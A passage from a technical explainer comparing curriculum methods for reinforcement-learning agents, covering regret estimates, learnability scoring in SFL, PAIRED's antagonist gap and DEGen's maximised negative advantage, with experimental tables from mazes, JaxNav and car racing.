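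The high success rates are weaker evidence than they seem. Random levels have a mean success rate of 0.69 but almost no learnability, so the student must nearly always solve about 70% of them and nearly always fail the rest. Some of the levels it fails will be impossible. A good estimate of regret should keep impossible levels out of the store, which would raise the store's success rate above that of the random sample.

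Learnability is more informative. Despite the scoring, the stored levels were hardly more learnable than levels drawn at random. Part of the gap between 0.02 and 0.22 comes from how many levels each method kept. In the single-robot experiments, PLR kept 1,000 levels and ACCEL 8,000, whereas SFL kept the best 100 out of 5,000. If 5,000 levels have a mean learnability of 0.01, even the best 1,000 can average no more than 0.05.

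But the size of the stores cannot explain why learnability was just as low among the 50 levels with the highest PVL or MaxMC scores. A store of 1,000 levels with a mean learnability of 0.02 could contain 50 levels close to the maximum of 0.25, and a score that tracked learnability would have ranked them first. Rutherford and colleagues also found no statistically significant correlation between score and learnability within the stores. That result is less surprising, because only high-scoring levels enter a store, and the narrower range of scores makes a correlation harder to detect.

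Under MaxMC, ACCEL's levels were even easier for its students than PLR's, with a mean success rate of 0.97 compared with 0.84. If the score rises with success rate, ACCEL's search through small edits should lead to ever easier levels, which would be a mild form of exploitation on top of the misranking that PLR already shows. Alternatively, edits to solvable levels may mostly produce solvable levels, so fewer impossible ones enter the store and the average success rate rises. The numbers fit both explanations. ACCEL's levels had the most walls of any method, which made them look harder, but they required little complicated manoeuvring.

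### The oracle test

If the estimates are at fault and not the idea of training on high regret, then a curriculum with the correct regret should do well. Rutherford and colleagues tested this with an oracle. They used the procedure of SFL but replaced its score with 1 − p, and they drew only solvable levels. For the single robot, the settings were as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 random levels and let the student play each for 2,000 steps.
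2. Keep the 100 levels with the highest score.
3. Train on these for 50 updates, then start again with new random levels.

After training, each student made ten attempts at each of 10,000 new random levels, all solvable. The counts below come from success rates averaged over each method's training runs.

| Curriculum | Levels solved at least 90% of the time | Levels solved less than 10% of the time |
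|---|---|---|
| Oracle (1 − p, solvable levels only) | 9,835 | 37 |
| SFL | 9,797 | 28 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 9,625 | 91 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 9,459 | 85 |
| Domain randomisation | 9,386 | 179 |

Every method solved most of the levels, so the methods differed mainly on the few hundred that remained. The results for the oracle and SFL were too similar to rank, and both left far fewer levels unsolved than the other methods. Only the oracle matched SFL on a set of hard levels designed by hand.

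PLR still did better than domain randomisation here, although its score favoured mastered levels. Replaying fewer hopeless levels than a random draw would contain may have helped. A score can therefore improve training by avoiding some hopeless levels, even if it ranks the remaining levels badly.

Rutherford and colleagues conclude from the oracle's success that earlier methods performed poorly because their approximations of regret were flawed. The comparison with PLR alone does not establish this, because the oracle had other advantages. It scored each level after 2,000 steps, about four times as many as the 512 used by PLR. It also discarded its old levels every 50 updates, so its scores were never far out of date. Finally, it had exact information about which levels were solvable, which no estimate based on the student's own episodes can provide.

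That last advantage was essential. When Rutherford and colleagues used 1 − p on unrestricted random levels, the curriculum performed poorly because it prioritised impossible ones. An impossible level has a success rate of 0, so it gets the maximum score of 1, tied only with solvable levels that the student has never solved. Selecting the top 100 levels makes this worse. If 2% of random levels were impossible, a draw of 5,000 would contain about 100 of them, enough to fill every place. Scoring a small minority of levels wrongly can therefore fill the whole curriculum with them, even when levels are generated at random and not designed to exploit the error.

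In a further experiment, Rutherford and colleagues avoided most of the problem by giving levels that the student never solved a score of 0 and otherwise lowering the score linearly as the success rate rose. This score approximates regret without an oracle, and it performed about as well as learnability in JaxNav. However, it also gives 0 to solvable levels that the student has not yet solved, where true regret is highest. The result suggests that the student did not need to train on those levels in JaxNav, perhaps because it learned to solve them by practising on slightly easier ones.

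### Swapping the scores

To separate the effect of the score from that of the rest of the procedure, Rutherford and colleagues swapped scores between the methods, in JaxNav and in mazes. They first replaced MaxMC with learnability in PLR and ACCEL, without changing how these methods store, edit and replay levels. Students improved in both cases, which supports the view that MaxMC had been limiting the methods. However, some of the improvement may come from additional data, because the student plays each new level for longer when computing learnability, as in SFL, than it did with MaxMC.

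The reverse exchange is a cleaner test. SFL kept its large random draws and its regular fresh start, but ranked the levels by PVL or MaxMC. The test used stores of 100 and 1,000 levels to check that the result did not depend on size. SFL with learnability outperformed all the other combinations. Since PVL and MaxMC did worse even with SFL's generous sampling, their weakness cannot be only that PLR gives them too few episodes. At least part of the problem must be in the formulas or the critic's predictions, but the experiment does not show which. Repeating it with a better critic, such as one that could see the whole map during training, would have separated the two explanations.

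Neither exchange involves true regret. The exchanges show that learnability is a better score than PVL and MaxMC in these environments, but a score can be worse than learnability without being a bad estimate of regret. The evidence that PVL and MaxMC estimate regret badly has to come from the oracle and the negative relation between the scores and 1 − p.

A cruder score helps show how much the ranking errors hurt performance. It assigned the same value to every level that the student solved sometimes but not always, and zero to the rest. It did worse than learnability but still outperformed PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav. Leaving out the levels that the student always or never solved therefore worked better than ranking levels by PVL or MaxMC, although this filter also benefited from SFL's longer scoring episodes.

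The second score rose linearly with the success rate and dropped to zero only for levels the student always solved. It deliberately reproduced the bias seen in the plots, and it performed significantly worse than learnability in JaxNav. A score that peaked at a success rate of 0.99 also did poorly. These results link the bias to worse performance more directly than the correlations do, because only the preference for nearly mastered levels changes.

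But the harm depends on the environment. Rutherford and colleagues repeated the test in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world in which each task has its own rules and goal, drawn from a collection of 3 million tasks. The score that favoured high success rates came closest to learnability there, while the approximation of regret that had worked well in JaxNav did poorly. Students in XLand-Minigrid solved no more than about a quarter of the evaluation tasks on average, compared with well over 90% in JaxNav. When most tasks are too hard, favouring the easier ones probably does little harm and may even help.

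## Sampling for learnability: the proposed replacement and its own estimation errors

Learnability requires less information than regret. To compute p(1 − p), a curriculum needs only the student's success rate p on a level, which it can measure by letting the student play. It doesn't need a critic or the best achievable return. It also doesn't need to know whether a level is solvable, because a level the student never solves scores zero either way. But the measured success rate has its own errors, and p(1 − p), unlike regret, doesn't measure whether the student can still improve.

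### Goals of intermediate difficulty

The idea is older than the regret game. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach any point in a U-shaped maze, rewarding it only on arrival. They chose goals with a success rate between 0.1 and 0.9, which they called goals of intermediate difficulty, because the robot gets no reward to learn from if it never reaches a goal and has nothing to improve if it always does. They estimated the success rate from the robot's attempts in the previous round of training.

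A second network learned to propose such goals. Only about 20% of the goals in training fell within the band, yet the robot learned faster than with goals drawn uniformly. Discarding every goal outside the band gave only slightly better results and took far more attempts. Results were much the same for any lower limit below 0.25 and any upper limit above 0.75.

### Where p(1 − p) comes from

A band treats all goals inside it as equally useful. *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro et al., 2023) instead derives a graded score, ProCuRL, from a simple model of learning in which each task lasts one step and offers two actions. The right action reaches the goal with probability p*, and the wrong one never does. If the student picks the right action with probability q, its success rate is p = p*·q.

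The student learns by REINFORCE, a basic method that here changes the policy only after a reward. A success occurs with probability p and shifts the student's parameters towards the right action by an amount proportional to 1 − q. Since q = p/p*, the expected progress from one attempt is:

Expected gain = 2η·p·(1 − p/p*)

Here η is the learning rate. When p* is 1, the gain is proportional to p(1 − p). It is small for a student that rarely succeeds, because that student rarely learns anything, and for one that nearly always succeeds, because it has little left to change.

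The general ProCuRL score is p(p* − p), the success rate multiplied by the regret. Because p* is usually unknown, Tzannetos and colleagues set it to 1, expecting that an ideal policy would succeed at every task in their pool. This turns their score into learnability, p(1 − p).

Some of the model's simplifications are harmless. It measures progress by how far the parameters are from their ideal values rather than by success rate. For small updates, the expected rise in success rate is proportional to the square of the same formula, so the ranking stays the same. The model also has no critic, but adding one would not change the average update.

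The assumption that tasks are independent matters more. In the model, practice on one task has no effect on any other, whereas a maze curriculum is only useful if practice on one maze helps with the next. A level that teaches a widely useful skill could be worth more than another with the same success rate, but p(1 − p) gives both the same score.

The model also assumes that the student learns nothing from failure. A second derivation in the same paper relaxes this. The student's success rate moves a fraction α of the way towards p* after a success and a fraction β after a failure, so that:

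Expected gain = (p* − p)·(αp + β(1 − p))

With β = 0, the gain is again proportional to p(p* − p). But if the student learns as much from failures as from successes (β = α), the gain is proportional to p* − p, which is regret. With p* = 1, the success rate that gives the largest gain falls from 0.5 when β = 0 to one third when β is a quarter of α, and to 0 when β is half of α. The choice between learnability and regret therefore depends partly on how much a student learns from failed attempts.

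Tzannetos and colleagues compared several ways of choosing tasks in two environments that reward only success. In one, the student steers a point mass through a gate, and in the other it rearranges markers on a small grid. The table gives average success after a million training steps.

| Tasks favoured | Point mass | Grid puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| High p(1 − p), with p measured | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| High V(1 − V), with V from the critic | 0.71 | 0.71 |
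| High PLR score | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| None (random choice) | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| High 1 − p | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If every task in the pool is solvable, 1 − p is the true regret, yet choosing tasks by it failed completely. At the start of training the student fails almost every task, and the tasks with the highest regret give it no reward. In JaxNav, by contrast, a curriculum based on true regret did about as well as SFL. Students there solve most random levels, and they also earn small rewards for moving towards the goal, which let them learn something from failed attempts.

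Measuring p raised the total to 17 million steps for the point mass and 34 million for the puzzles, whereas the version that used the critic needed no extra steps. But the critic-based version hardly improved on PLR, and the differences were well within the margins of error. Learnability loses much of its advantage if it relies on the critic again.

A shorter argument for the same formula is that p(1 − p) is the variance of an attempt's outcome, if success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so it measures how inconsistent the student is. Rutherford and colleagues also describe it as the chance of a useful experience, p, multiplied by the room for improvement, 1 − p. In the simplified model used earlier, PVL has the same expected value if the critic is accurate. SFL estimates p(1 − p) by counting successes, which avoids the critic's errors.

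### The algorithm and its cost

SFL alternates between scoring and training on the same schedule as the oracle curriculum in the previous section. In JaxNav with a single robot, it scores 5,000 random levels for 2,000 steps each, then trains for 50 updates on levels drawn uniformly from the 100 highest-scoring. Unlike the oracle, it ranks levels by p(1 − p) and does not exclude impossible ones first.

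In Minigrid, a standard maze environment, half of the training levels were stored levels and the rest were new random ones. In JaxNav, training only on stored levels worked better.

A round in JaxNav uses 10 million steps for scoring and about 6.6 million for training, which is about 65,000 training steps per stored level. Scoring is still fast because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics processor and SFL does not update the policy on these steps. A full SFL training run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 each for PLR and domain randomisation. The robust versions of PLR and ACCEL, which also run the agent on new levels without training on them, took 84 and 98 minutes.

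The overhead is sometimes larger. With four robots, SFL took about 25 hours and ACCEL 18 on the same type of graphics card. In XLand-Minigrid, the grid world with varying rules, Monette and colleagues recorded more than 9 hours for SFL and less than 3 for PLR. On a slow simulator or a physical robot, running time would depend mainly on the number of steps, and SFL's rounds in JaxNav use two and a half times as many steps as training alone.

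Rutherford and colleagues took some care to make the comparison fair. In single-robot JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, they gave SFL fewer updates to compensate for its scoring time. They also tuned SFL less, using 60 trial runs in JaxNav compared with 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL.

### Testing students on their own worst levels

Earlier studies mostly tested students on a handful of hand-designed levels. Rutherford and colleagues considered such sets arbitrary and added a worst-case evaluation. It uses the ten attempts at each of the 10,000 solvable random levels mentioned earlier to find the α% of levels with the lowest success rates. The student then plays these levels again, and its score is the average success rate in the new attempts.

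The new attempts are essential. Suppose a student has a success rate of exactly 0.9 on every level. By chance, about 128 of the 10,000 levels would show six or fewer successes in ten attempts, so the worst 1% would appear to have success rates of 0.6 or less. In new attempts, the average on those levels would return to 0.9. Even with new attempts, a smaller error remains because some levels are selected through bad luck rather than difficulty, so the result tends to be slightly better than the student's true average on its hardest levels.

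In this evaluation, SFL did best in single-robot JaxNav over a wide range of α, and only the regret oracle was comparable. It also outperformed PLR and domain randomisation in XLand-Minigrid, where ACCEL could not be used because the tasks come from a fixed collection. With four robots, Rutherford and colleagues scored each level by summing the robots' separate learnabilities. SFL again did best, both on hand-designed maps with one to ten robots and on 100 random maps.

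The results are closer on Minigrid, where most methods performed similarly on the hand-designed mazes and SFL was significantly better only in the worst-case evaluation. On average across training runs, SFL's students solved 9,864 of the 10,000 random mazes at least 90% of the time, compared with 9,848 for robust PLR and 9,643 for domain randomisation. SFL had no advantage on mazes with half the usual number of walls.

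The worst-case evaluation covers only random levels, the kind SFL also trains on, so it is a weaker test than the minimax regret guarantee, which covers every level the generator could build. Later results in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, were much less favourable to SFL. However, Rutherford and colleagues note on their project page that the developers of Kinetix, a set of physics-based tasks, trained their general agent with SFL and got far better results than with domain randomisation.

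It is less certain that the score should peak at exactly 0.5. When Rutherford and colleagues moved the peak in JaxNav, a peak at p = 0.6 worked best, and performance declined slightly as the peak moved higher. The ProCuRL model does not explain this, because learning from failure or a p* below 1 would put the best success rate below 0.5. The difference from 0.5 was small, though, and all of these scores were still zero for levels the student always or never solved.

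### Errors in the measured success rate

SFL does not know p. It uses the fraction of successes in n attempts, and this makes the score too low on average:

Expected score = (1 − 1/n)·p(1 − p)

A student tends to look more consistent over a few attempts than it really is. After a single attempt, for example, the measured success rate is 0 or 1, so the learnability score is always zero.

If every level gets the same number of attempts, this bias lowers all scores by the same factor and does not affect the ranking. But SFL gives each level the same number of steps, so levels with longer attempts get fewer of them. A level with a true learnability of 0.25 scores 0.24 on average with 20 attempts, but 0.19 with 4. Multiplying each score by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of attempts, would remove the bias. But it would also raise the scores of levels with few attempts that scored high by chance,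 so it would not help with the selection problem.

That problem arises because SFL keeps only the highest-scoring levels, and some levels score highly by chance. Suppose that all 5,000 levels have a success rate of 0.9 and the student attempts each one four times. The student will succeed exactly twice on about 4.9% of them, or 243 levels. These levels get the maximum score of 0.25, although their true learnability is 0.09, and there are more than enough to fill all 100 places.

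Random levels in JaxNav are more varied. The next calculation uses an invented mix whose averages roughly match those reported for random levels: 3,450 levels with p = 0.99, 1,450 that the student never solves and 100 with p = 0.5. Ideally, SFL would keep exactly the 100 levels with p = 0.5.

| Attempts per level | Levels with p = 0.5 among the 100 kept | Mean score of kept levels | Their true mean learnability |
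|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 93 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

With four attempts, nearly half of the stored levels are ones the student has almost mastered, but one could not tell this from the scores alone. With 20 attempts, the problem practically disappears.

This matters for the reported result that SFL's selected levels had a mean learnability of 0.22. If that number came from the same attempts that SFL used to select the levels, it would be compatible with any row of the table. Rutherford and colleagues do not say whether they used new attempts, although they do for the worst-case evaluation. They must have run extra attempts for PLR and ACCEL, which do not measure success rates themselves, and they may have treated SFL's levels the same way. But they also report an average for all the levels that SFL sampled, and that average probably came from the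 scoring attempts. The 0.22 may therefore be too high.

The estimate is probably not far off in JaxNav, because 2,000 steps allow a reasonable number of attempts. The robot moves at most 1 metre per second, with ten steps per second, so a 10-metre route takes at least 100 steps and the student could complete it up to 20 times. Doubling the scoring time to 4,000 steps did not improve performance, and halving it reduced performance only slightly. If levels that scored highly by chance had been a serious problem, more attempts should have helped.

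SFL also limits the effect of luck by drawing new levels every 50 updates, so a level that scored well by chance stays for only one round. Tzannetos and colleagues call choosing the single highest-scoring task "brittle" when the success rates contain errors, and instead draw tasks at random, with higher-scoring tasks more likely. These errors matter more when each attempt takes a lot of compute, as in the training of language models, where researchers now use the same score.

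### The coin-flip level

The other main weakness of learnability is that chance outcomes raise the score, and more attempts cannot correct this. PVL, MaxMC and the standard deviation of returns have the same weakness. If a gate in front of the goal opens on half of all attempts, whatever the student does, a student that always walks straight to the gate has nothing left to learn, but learnability stays at its maximum of 0.25.

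Rutherford and colleagues therefore restrict SFL to deterministic tasks with a yes-or-no outcome. In a deterministic level with one robot, results vary only because the student samples its actions at random, and training can remove that variation. When the environment itself is random, the score also includes variation that training cannot remove. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that measures of intermediate difficulty are generally sensitive to this randomness. Florensa and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that some policy can reliably reach every reachable goal.

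Like true regret, the full ProCuRL score is zero on the coin-flip level because p equals p*. Setting p* to 1 causes the error. Tzannetos and colleagues acknowledge that this can mislead the curriculum, for example when p* is below 0.5 on every task. In that case p(1 − p) keeps rising until p reaches p*, so tasks the student has mastered can outrank those on which it could still improve.

One suggestion is to estimate p* from the student's best attempts. This would not help on a level where a coin flip decides whether the gate opens, because the best attempts are the ones in which it opened, and they would put p* at 1. MaxMC overrates such levels for the same reason.

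Coin-flip levels would also take up more of the curriculum over time, because an ordinary level drops out of the top 100 once the student has learned it, while levels with random outcomes keep their scores and return in every new draw. A learned generator that could place coin-flip gates could exploit this, getting the maximum score indefinitely while the student learned nothing. It could not gain much from luck in the scoring attempts, because the average score still peaks at a true success rate of one half. The SFL experiments used deterministic environments, so they do not show how large this effect would be.

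### From success rates to returns

Many tasks have more than two outcomes. A game that gives points for dozens of separate achievements, for example, may have no single success rate. Since p(1 − p) is the variance of a binary outcome, Rutherford and colleagues suggested using the variance of returns over repeated attempts for these tasks. Korshunova and colleagues had already used the standard deviation similarly in Procgen.

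Monette and colleagues found that this was not enough. In several environments, returns varied most on levels where the student did very badly. They therefore multiplied the standard deviation by a bell curve that favours levels with a typical average return:

Score = s·N(m; M, S²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the student's returns on the level and m is their mean. M and S are the mean and standard deviation of m across all stored levels, and N is the height of a normal curve at m. A level whose mean return is two standard deviations from M gets 14% of the weight of a level whose mean return equals M.

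The bell curve makes a level's score depend on how the student does on other levels, so for yes-or-no tasks the score no longer always peaks at p = 0.5. If the student's success rate on the stored levels averages 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.2, a level with p = 0.9 scores more than four times as high as one with p = 0.5, and the curriculum would again favour nearly mastered levels. Monette and colleagues checked their score in Minigrid, where it picked out levels of intermediate difficulty, but they used a student a quarter of the way through training. The problem would be more likely to appear later, when success rates are higher. The coin-flip problem also remains, and Monette and colleagues limit the new score to deterministic tasks.

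Their convergence proof does not cover learnability in either form. It requires a zero-sum game between the generator and the student, as when the generator's score is regret or the negative of the student's return. Learnability does not meet this condition, because a student that improves from p = 0.2 to p = 0.5 raises its own return and also the generator's score, from 0.16 to 0.25. The proof allows for noise in the measured returns but assumes an unbiased estimate of regret, and both PVL and MaxMC are biased.

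Monette and colleagues combined their method, NCC, with several scores, and the best score depended on the environment. In XLand-Minigrid, NCC with learnability considerably outperformed earlier methods, but NCC with PVL did not. In Craftax, a survival game with many separate rewards, NCC and SFL performed about equally well with the generalised score, and both did better than PLR with MaxMC. The researchers could compute true regret only in Minigrid, where NCC with true regret clearly outperformed every other method in the worst-case evaluation, including SFL and NCC with learnability.

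## Generators trained to maximise the estimate: PAIRED and DEGen

PLR and SFL can only choose among randomly drawn levels, whereas a learned generator is rewarded for building levels with high scores, including levels whose scores are too high. PAIRED and DEGen both use such a generator. PAIRED compares the student with a second agent, and DEGen builds a maze while the student explores it.

### PAIRED and its second agent

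PAIRED trains three neural networks together. They are the student, which Dennis and colleagues call the protagonist, a second agent called the antagonist, and the generator. The antagonist's return stands in for the unknown best return:

Estimated regret = antagonist's return − student's return

If the antagonist played every level perfectly, this gap would equal the true regret. In practice, the antagonist has the same design as the student and learns from the same levels. To reduce noise, both agents play each level several times, and the estimate becomes the antagonist's best return minus the student's average return. One training round goes as follows:

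1. The generator places the start, the goal and the walls, one object per step.
2. The student and the antagonist each play several episodes in the finished maze.
3. The program subtracts the student's average return from the antagonist's best.
4. It updates the generator and the antagonist to increase this gap, and the student to reduce it.

In their maze experiments, Dennis and colleagues also set negative gaps to zero. In some experiments, they trained both agents on the ordinary maze reward instead of the gap, and the students then solved longer mazes. The researchers suspect the gap is too noisy a reward for the agents because it also depends on the other agent's luck.

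### Where the gap goes wrong

On a deterministic level, the antagonist cannot earn more than the best possible return, so the gap is at most the true regret, apart from chance variation in the student's average. PVL and MaxMC can far exceed the regret when the critic underestimates the student's return. The gap's errors are mostly underestimates, and they are largest where the antagonist is weak. The numbers below are invented and assume a reward of 1 for success.

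| Maze | Antagonist's success rate | Student's success rate | Average gap | Gap with the antagonist's best of four | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room that suits the antagonist's habits | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| Winding maze | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| Solvable maze that needs a skill neither agent has | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

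Taking the antagonist's best attempt corrects most of the error in the winding maze. It cannot help in the third maze, where both agents always fail, so the generator gets no reward for that maze even though it has the highest regret.

The open room has the largest gap, although it may teach the student very little. If the antagonist happens to turn left at the start and the student happens to turn right, the generator can create a large gap by putting the goal on the left. This regret is real, but it comes from the student's habit of turning right rather than from the difficulty of the maze.

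Dennis and colleagues ran into joint failure when they tried a different generator, which went through all 169 tiles in order and chose what to put on each. The mazes the students solved had an average shortest path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the usual method. The researchers think the likely reason is that an untrained generator of this kind produces mostly impossible mazes, so the agents cannot learn and the gap gives the generator no signal.

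The gap also vanishes when both agents do equally well or equally badly. In *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), Gur, Jaques and colleagues trained a generator to build websites from parts such as text boxes and menus, while two agents learned to fill in the forms. PAIRED failed to learn in this setting, partly because the agents' returns were very similar early in training. Gur and colleagues then stopped assigning the agents fixed roles and subtracted the average of the two returns from the higher one. This equals half the absolute difference between the returns, so it is positive whichever agent does better.

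This worked much better, but the signal could still be tiny when both agents failed. They therefore added a second term that rewards the generator for using fewer page elements while the better agent's return is low, and for using more once that return is positive. The term improved results with and without fixed roles. However, it does not estimate regret, and it relies on the designer knowing that pages with more elements are harder.

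Dennis and colleagues had tried the same flexible roles in mazes and got worse results than with a fixed antagonist. They point to the assumption behind their proof that the student ends up with a minimax regret policy, which is that the generator and the antagonist could not increase the gap even by changing together. With flexible roles, the generator has no fixed partner. If we assume only that none of the three networks could do better by changing alone, Dennis and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the student does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. This guarantees little if the antagonist is poor.

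### Early success and the failure in car racing

In the original experiments, students trained with PAIRED solved the two corridor mazes in 40% and 18% of trials. Students trained on random levels never solved either maze, and those trained with a generator that only minimised the student's return solved them in 10% and 0% of trials. Each figure comes from five training runs with ten trials each.

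Jiang and colleagues later found that PLR trained for well under 250 million steps outperformed PAIRED trained for 3 billion. They also combined the two methods in REPAIRED, which stores the learned generator's levels and trains the agents only on those with high estimated regret. REPAIRED outperformed PAIRED in both mazes and car racing, but in car racing it still did worse than training on random tracks.

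*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examined the car-racing failure that Jiang and colleagues had reported. The generator chooses 12 points that define a closed track. The antagonist gained an early lead, and the student never caught up. The tracks became much simpler after about 2 million steps. After 5 million, the student still could not drive simple round tracks, although the antagonist had learned to do so with the same algorithm on the same tracks.

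The immediate problem was that the student did not learn from tracks where its regret was high, which is different from a generator finding levels where the score overestimates regret. The antagonist drove the round tracks well, so the student's true regret there was at least as large as the gap. The score may have missed harder tracks on which both agents drove badly, but even a generator with exact regret might have got stuck in the same way.

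Mediratta and colleagues tested two main remedies. One was to give the generator and both agents an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied choices. The other was imitation, which pulls the student's action probabilities towards the antagonist's. In a two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the student. The table shows average results on 20 Formula One tracks and 12 test mazes. The two maze columns differ in how many walls the training mazes could have.

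| Method | Car racing, return | Up to 25 walls, success rate | Up to 60 walls, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| With one-way imitation | 129 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| With two-way imitation | 220 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| With entropy bonus and one-way imitation | 386 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| With entropy bonus and two-way imitation | 641 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
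| Replay method used for comparison | 531 (robust PLR) | 0.64 (robust PLR) | 0.61 (ACCEL) |

Most of the improvement comes from the entropy bonus, which does not change the score. Much of PAIRED's trouble therefore came from how the networks learned rather than from the gap as an estimate. The mazes also support this explanation. Without the bonus, the generator's choices narrowed during training and it often built nearly empty mazes. In the 25-wall setting, both agents did about equally well on these mazes, so they earned the generator little reward. The generator seems to have stopped exploring before it found mazes that earned more.

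The evidence is confounded because the agents also received the bonus, which may have improved their learning. The bonus would also help against exploitation, because a generator that has to vary its levels cannot concentrate on the few whose scores are too high.

A further experiment separates the effect of the score from that of the generator more clearly. Mediratta and colleagues kept the antagonist's gap as the score but replaced the learned generator with ACCEL's random edits. In the mazes with up to 60 walls, average success rose from 0.21 to 0.50. ACCEL with PVL reached 0.61, but the difference between 0.50 and 0.61 is well within the margin of error. Changing the search method thus mattered more than changing the score. With one-way imitation added, the version using the antagonist's gap and random edits reached 0.79 in a second set of runs, compared with 0.75 for ACCEL. ACCEL's result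 had risen by 0.14 between the two sets, so small differences between these methods mean little.

### Building the maze as the student sees it

Mead and colleagues changed both the generator and the score. Their generator, DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation), does not finish a maze before the student enters it:

1. The student starts at a random position in a maze whose cells have no contents yet.
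2. The generator fills all the undecided cells in the student's 5-by-5 field of view, one at a time. For each, it chooses a wall, open floor or the goal, and in some experiments a key or a door.
3. The student moves or turns, which may bring new cells into view.
4. The generator fills these before the student acts again, and so on until the episode ends.

DEGen's advantage is that it rewards the generator for individual actions. PVL, MaxMC and Mead and colleagues' new score are all averages over the student's steps. A generator that builds the whole maze first receives this average as a single reward for dozens of placements. DEGen instead assigns each student step's contribution to the generator's most recent action. If a sharp change in the critic's prediction follows a new wall, the generator receives the reward for that change almost immediately. Walls that the student never sees could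 only add noise, and DEGen's generator does not place any.

DEGen also gets variety from the student's random moves, which affect what cells come into view, and from a training penalty that keeps the mix of cell contents close to 48.5% walls, 48.5% floor and 1% each for the goal, key and door. The generator can place at most one goal, but these rules don't require it to place any, so a score that overrates impossible mazes would be particularly harmful here.

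### Deriving maximised negative advantage

Mead and colleagues call their score maximised negative advantage (MNA). It starts from the definition of regret, which is the best achievable return minus the student's expected return. If the critic is exact, the expected return is the critic's prediction at the start of the episode, V(0). The best achievable return is unknown, but a single episode gives a lower bound on it.

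Suppose the student has taken k steps and the critic now predicts V(k). In a deterministic level, another policy could repeat those k steps, collect the same rewards, and then continue as the student would. Its expected return is:

B(k) = r(0) + γ·r(1) + … + γ^(k−1)·r(k−1) + γ^k·V(k)

The best policy does at least as well as the largest of these values, so:

Regret ≥ (largest B(k) in the episode) − V(0)

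For example, if the predictions in a maze without discounting are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, and the student then fails, the bound is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The student could always reach the position where its expected return is 0.7 by repeating its first step.

The bound depends on the critic being accurate. In the earlier example of a goal in plain view behind a wall, suppose the shortest route takes 200 steps. With the speed bonus and a limit of 250 steps, the best possible return is 0.28, and regret cannot be higher than that. A critic trained mostly on visible goals close to the student might output 0.9. The largest B(k) is then at least about 0.9, a return that no policy can achieve, and the supposed lower bound can be well above the true regret. A generator could exploit this error until the critic has learned from such mazes. The bound can also fail in levels with random events, because a lucky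 step cannot always be repeated.

Mead and colleagues reduce this risk by looking only n steps ahead. They also replace the prediction at the start with an estimate that uses the rewards the student actually received. Let B(t, n) be the rewards over the n steps from step t, plus the critic's prediction at the end of them, with the usual discounting. Then:

G(t, n) = (largest of B(t, 0), B(t, 1), …, B(t, n)) − B(t, n)

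G measures how far the expected return has fallen from its highest point within those n steps, and it is never negative. A small n gives the critic fewer chances to produce a misleading peak, but it may also miss real regret. The final score averages over different values of n, with the same kind of weights as in GAE, and then over all steps of the episode:

MNA = C · average over t of [(1 − λ) · sum over n of λⁿ·G(t, n)]

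C is 0 if the student has never solved the level and 1 otherwise. Averaging over all steps worked better than using only the first step, although the lower bound applies to the first.

In the three-step example with λ close to 1, the failed episode gives values of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, which average 0.6. A successful episode with the same predictions gives 0. PVL instead gives 0 for the failure and 0.47 for the success.

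### Why the two scores push a generator in opposite directions

The simplified model used earlier also applies to MNA. For a student with success rate p and a critic whose output stays at v, it gave an expected PVL of p(1 − v). On levels that the student has solved at least once, the same model gives:

Expected MNA = v(1 − p)

With an accurate critic, MNA and PVL both equal learnability. They differ when the critic predicts the same value for every level. If that value is 0.5, PVL is highest for the levels that the student has nearly mastered. MNA is 0.025, 0.25 and 0.475 for levels with success rates of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, which is the same order as true regret.

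This matters especially for DEGen, because the critic's prediction cannot reflect cells that do not exist yet. For a given prediction v, the generator increases PVL by making the rest of the maze easier and MNA by making the rest harder. MaxMC is also higher for easier mazes, because a short route makes success more likely and, with a speed bonus, raises the highest return. The model is crude, but it fits the misranking that Mead and colleagues suspect.

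In this model, MNA needs the factor C because v(1 − p) alone is highest at p = 0, so the generator could maximise its reward by blocking the goal or leaving it out. Checking whether a level is solvable is often too difficult, so Mead and colleagues treat every level that the student has never solved as impossible and set its score to zero. This has the same drawback as learnability, because solvable levels that the student always fails also score zero.

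The rule makes the score depend on the number of attempts. If the student plays a level n times and the score averages over those attempts, the model gives:

Expected MNA after n attempts = v·[(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ]

For a fixed v, the formula gives its highest value at a success rate of 0.5 with two attempts, 0.37 with four and 0.23 with ten. MNA therefore steers the generator towards mazes that the student occasionally solves. With one attempt, the formula gives zero for every level, because a failure triggers the rule and a success involves no drop in the expected return.

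### The central comparison

Mead and colleagues trained students in plain mazes and in mazes with a key and a locked door, then tested them on eight hand-designed mazes of each kind. Every test maze of the second kind required the key. The table shows average success rates over eight training runs. It gives words instead of numbers where Mead and colleagues published only learning curves.

| Generator | Score | Plain mazes | Key mazes |
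|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Builds the whole maze first | Antagonist's gap (PAIRED) | Similar to random | Extremely poor |
| Builds the whole maze first | MNA | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| DEGen | PVL or MaxMC | No better than random, usually worse | No better than random, usually worse |
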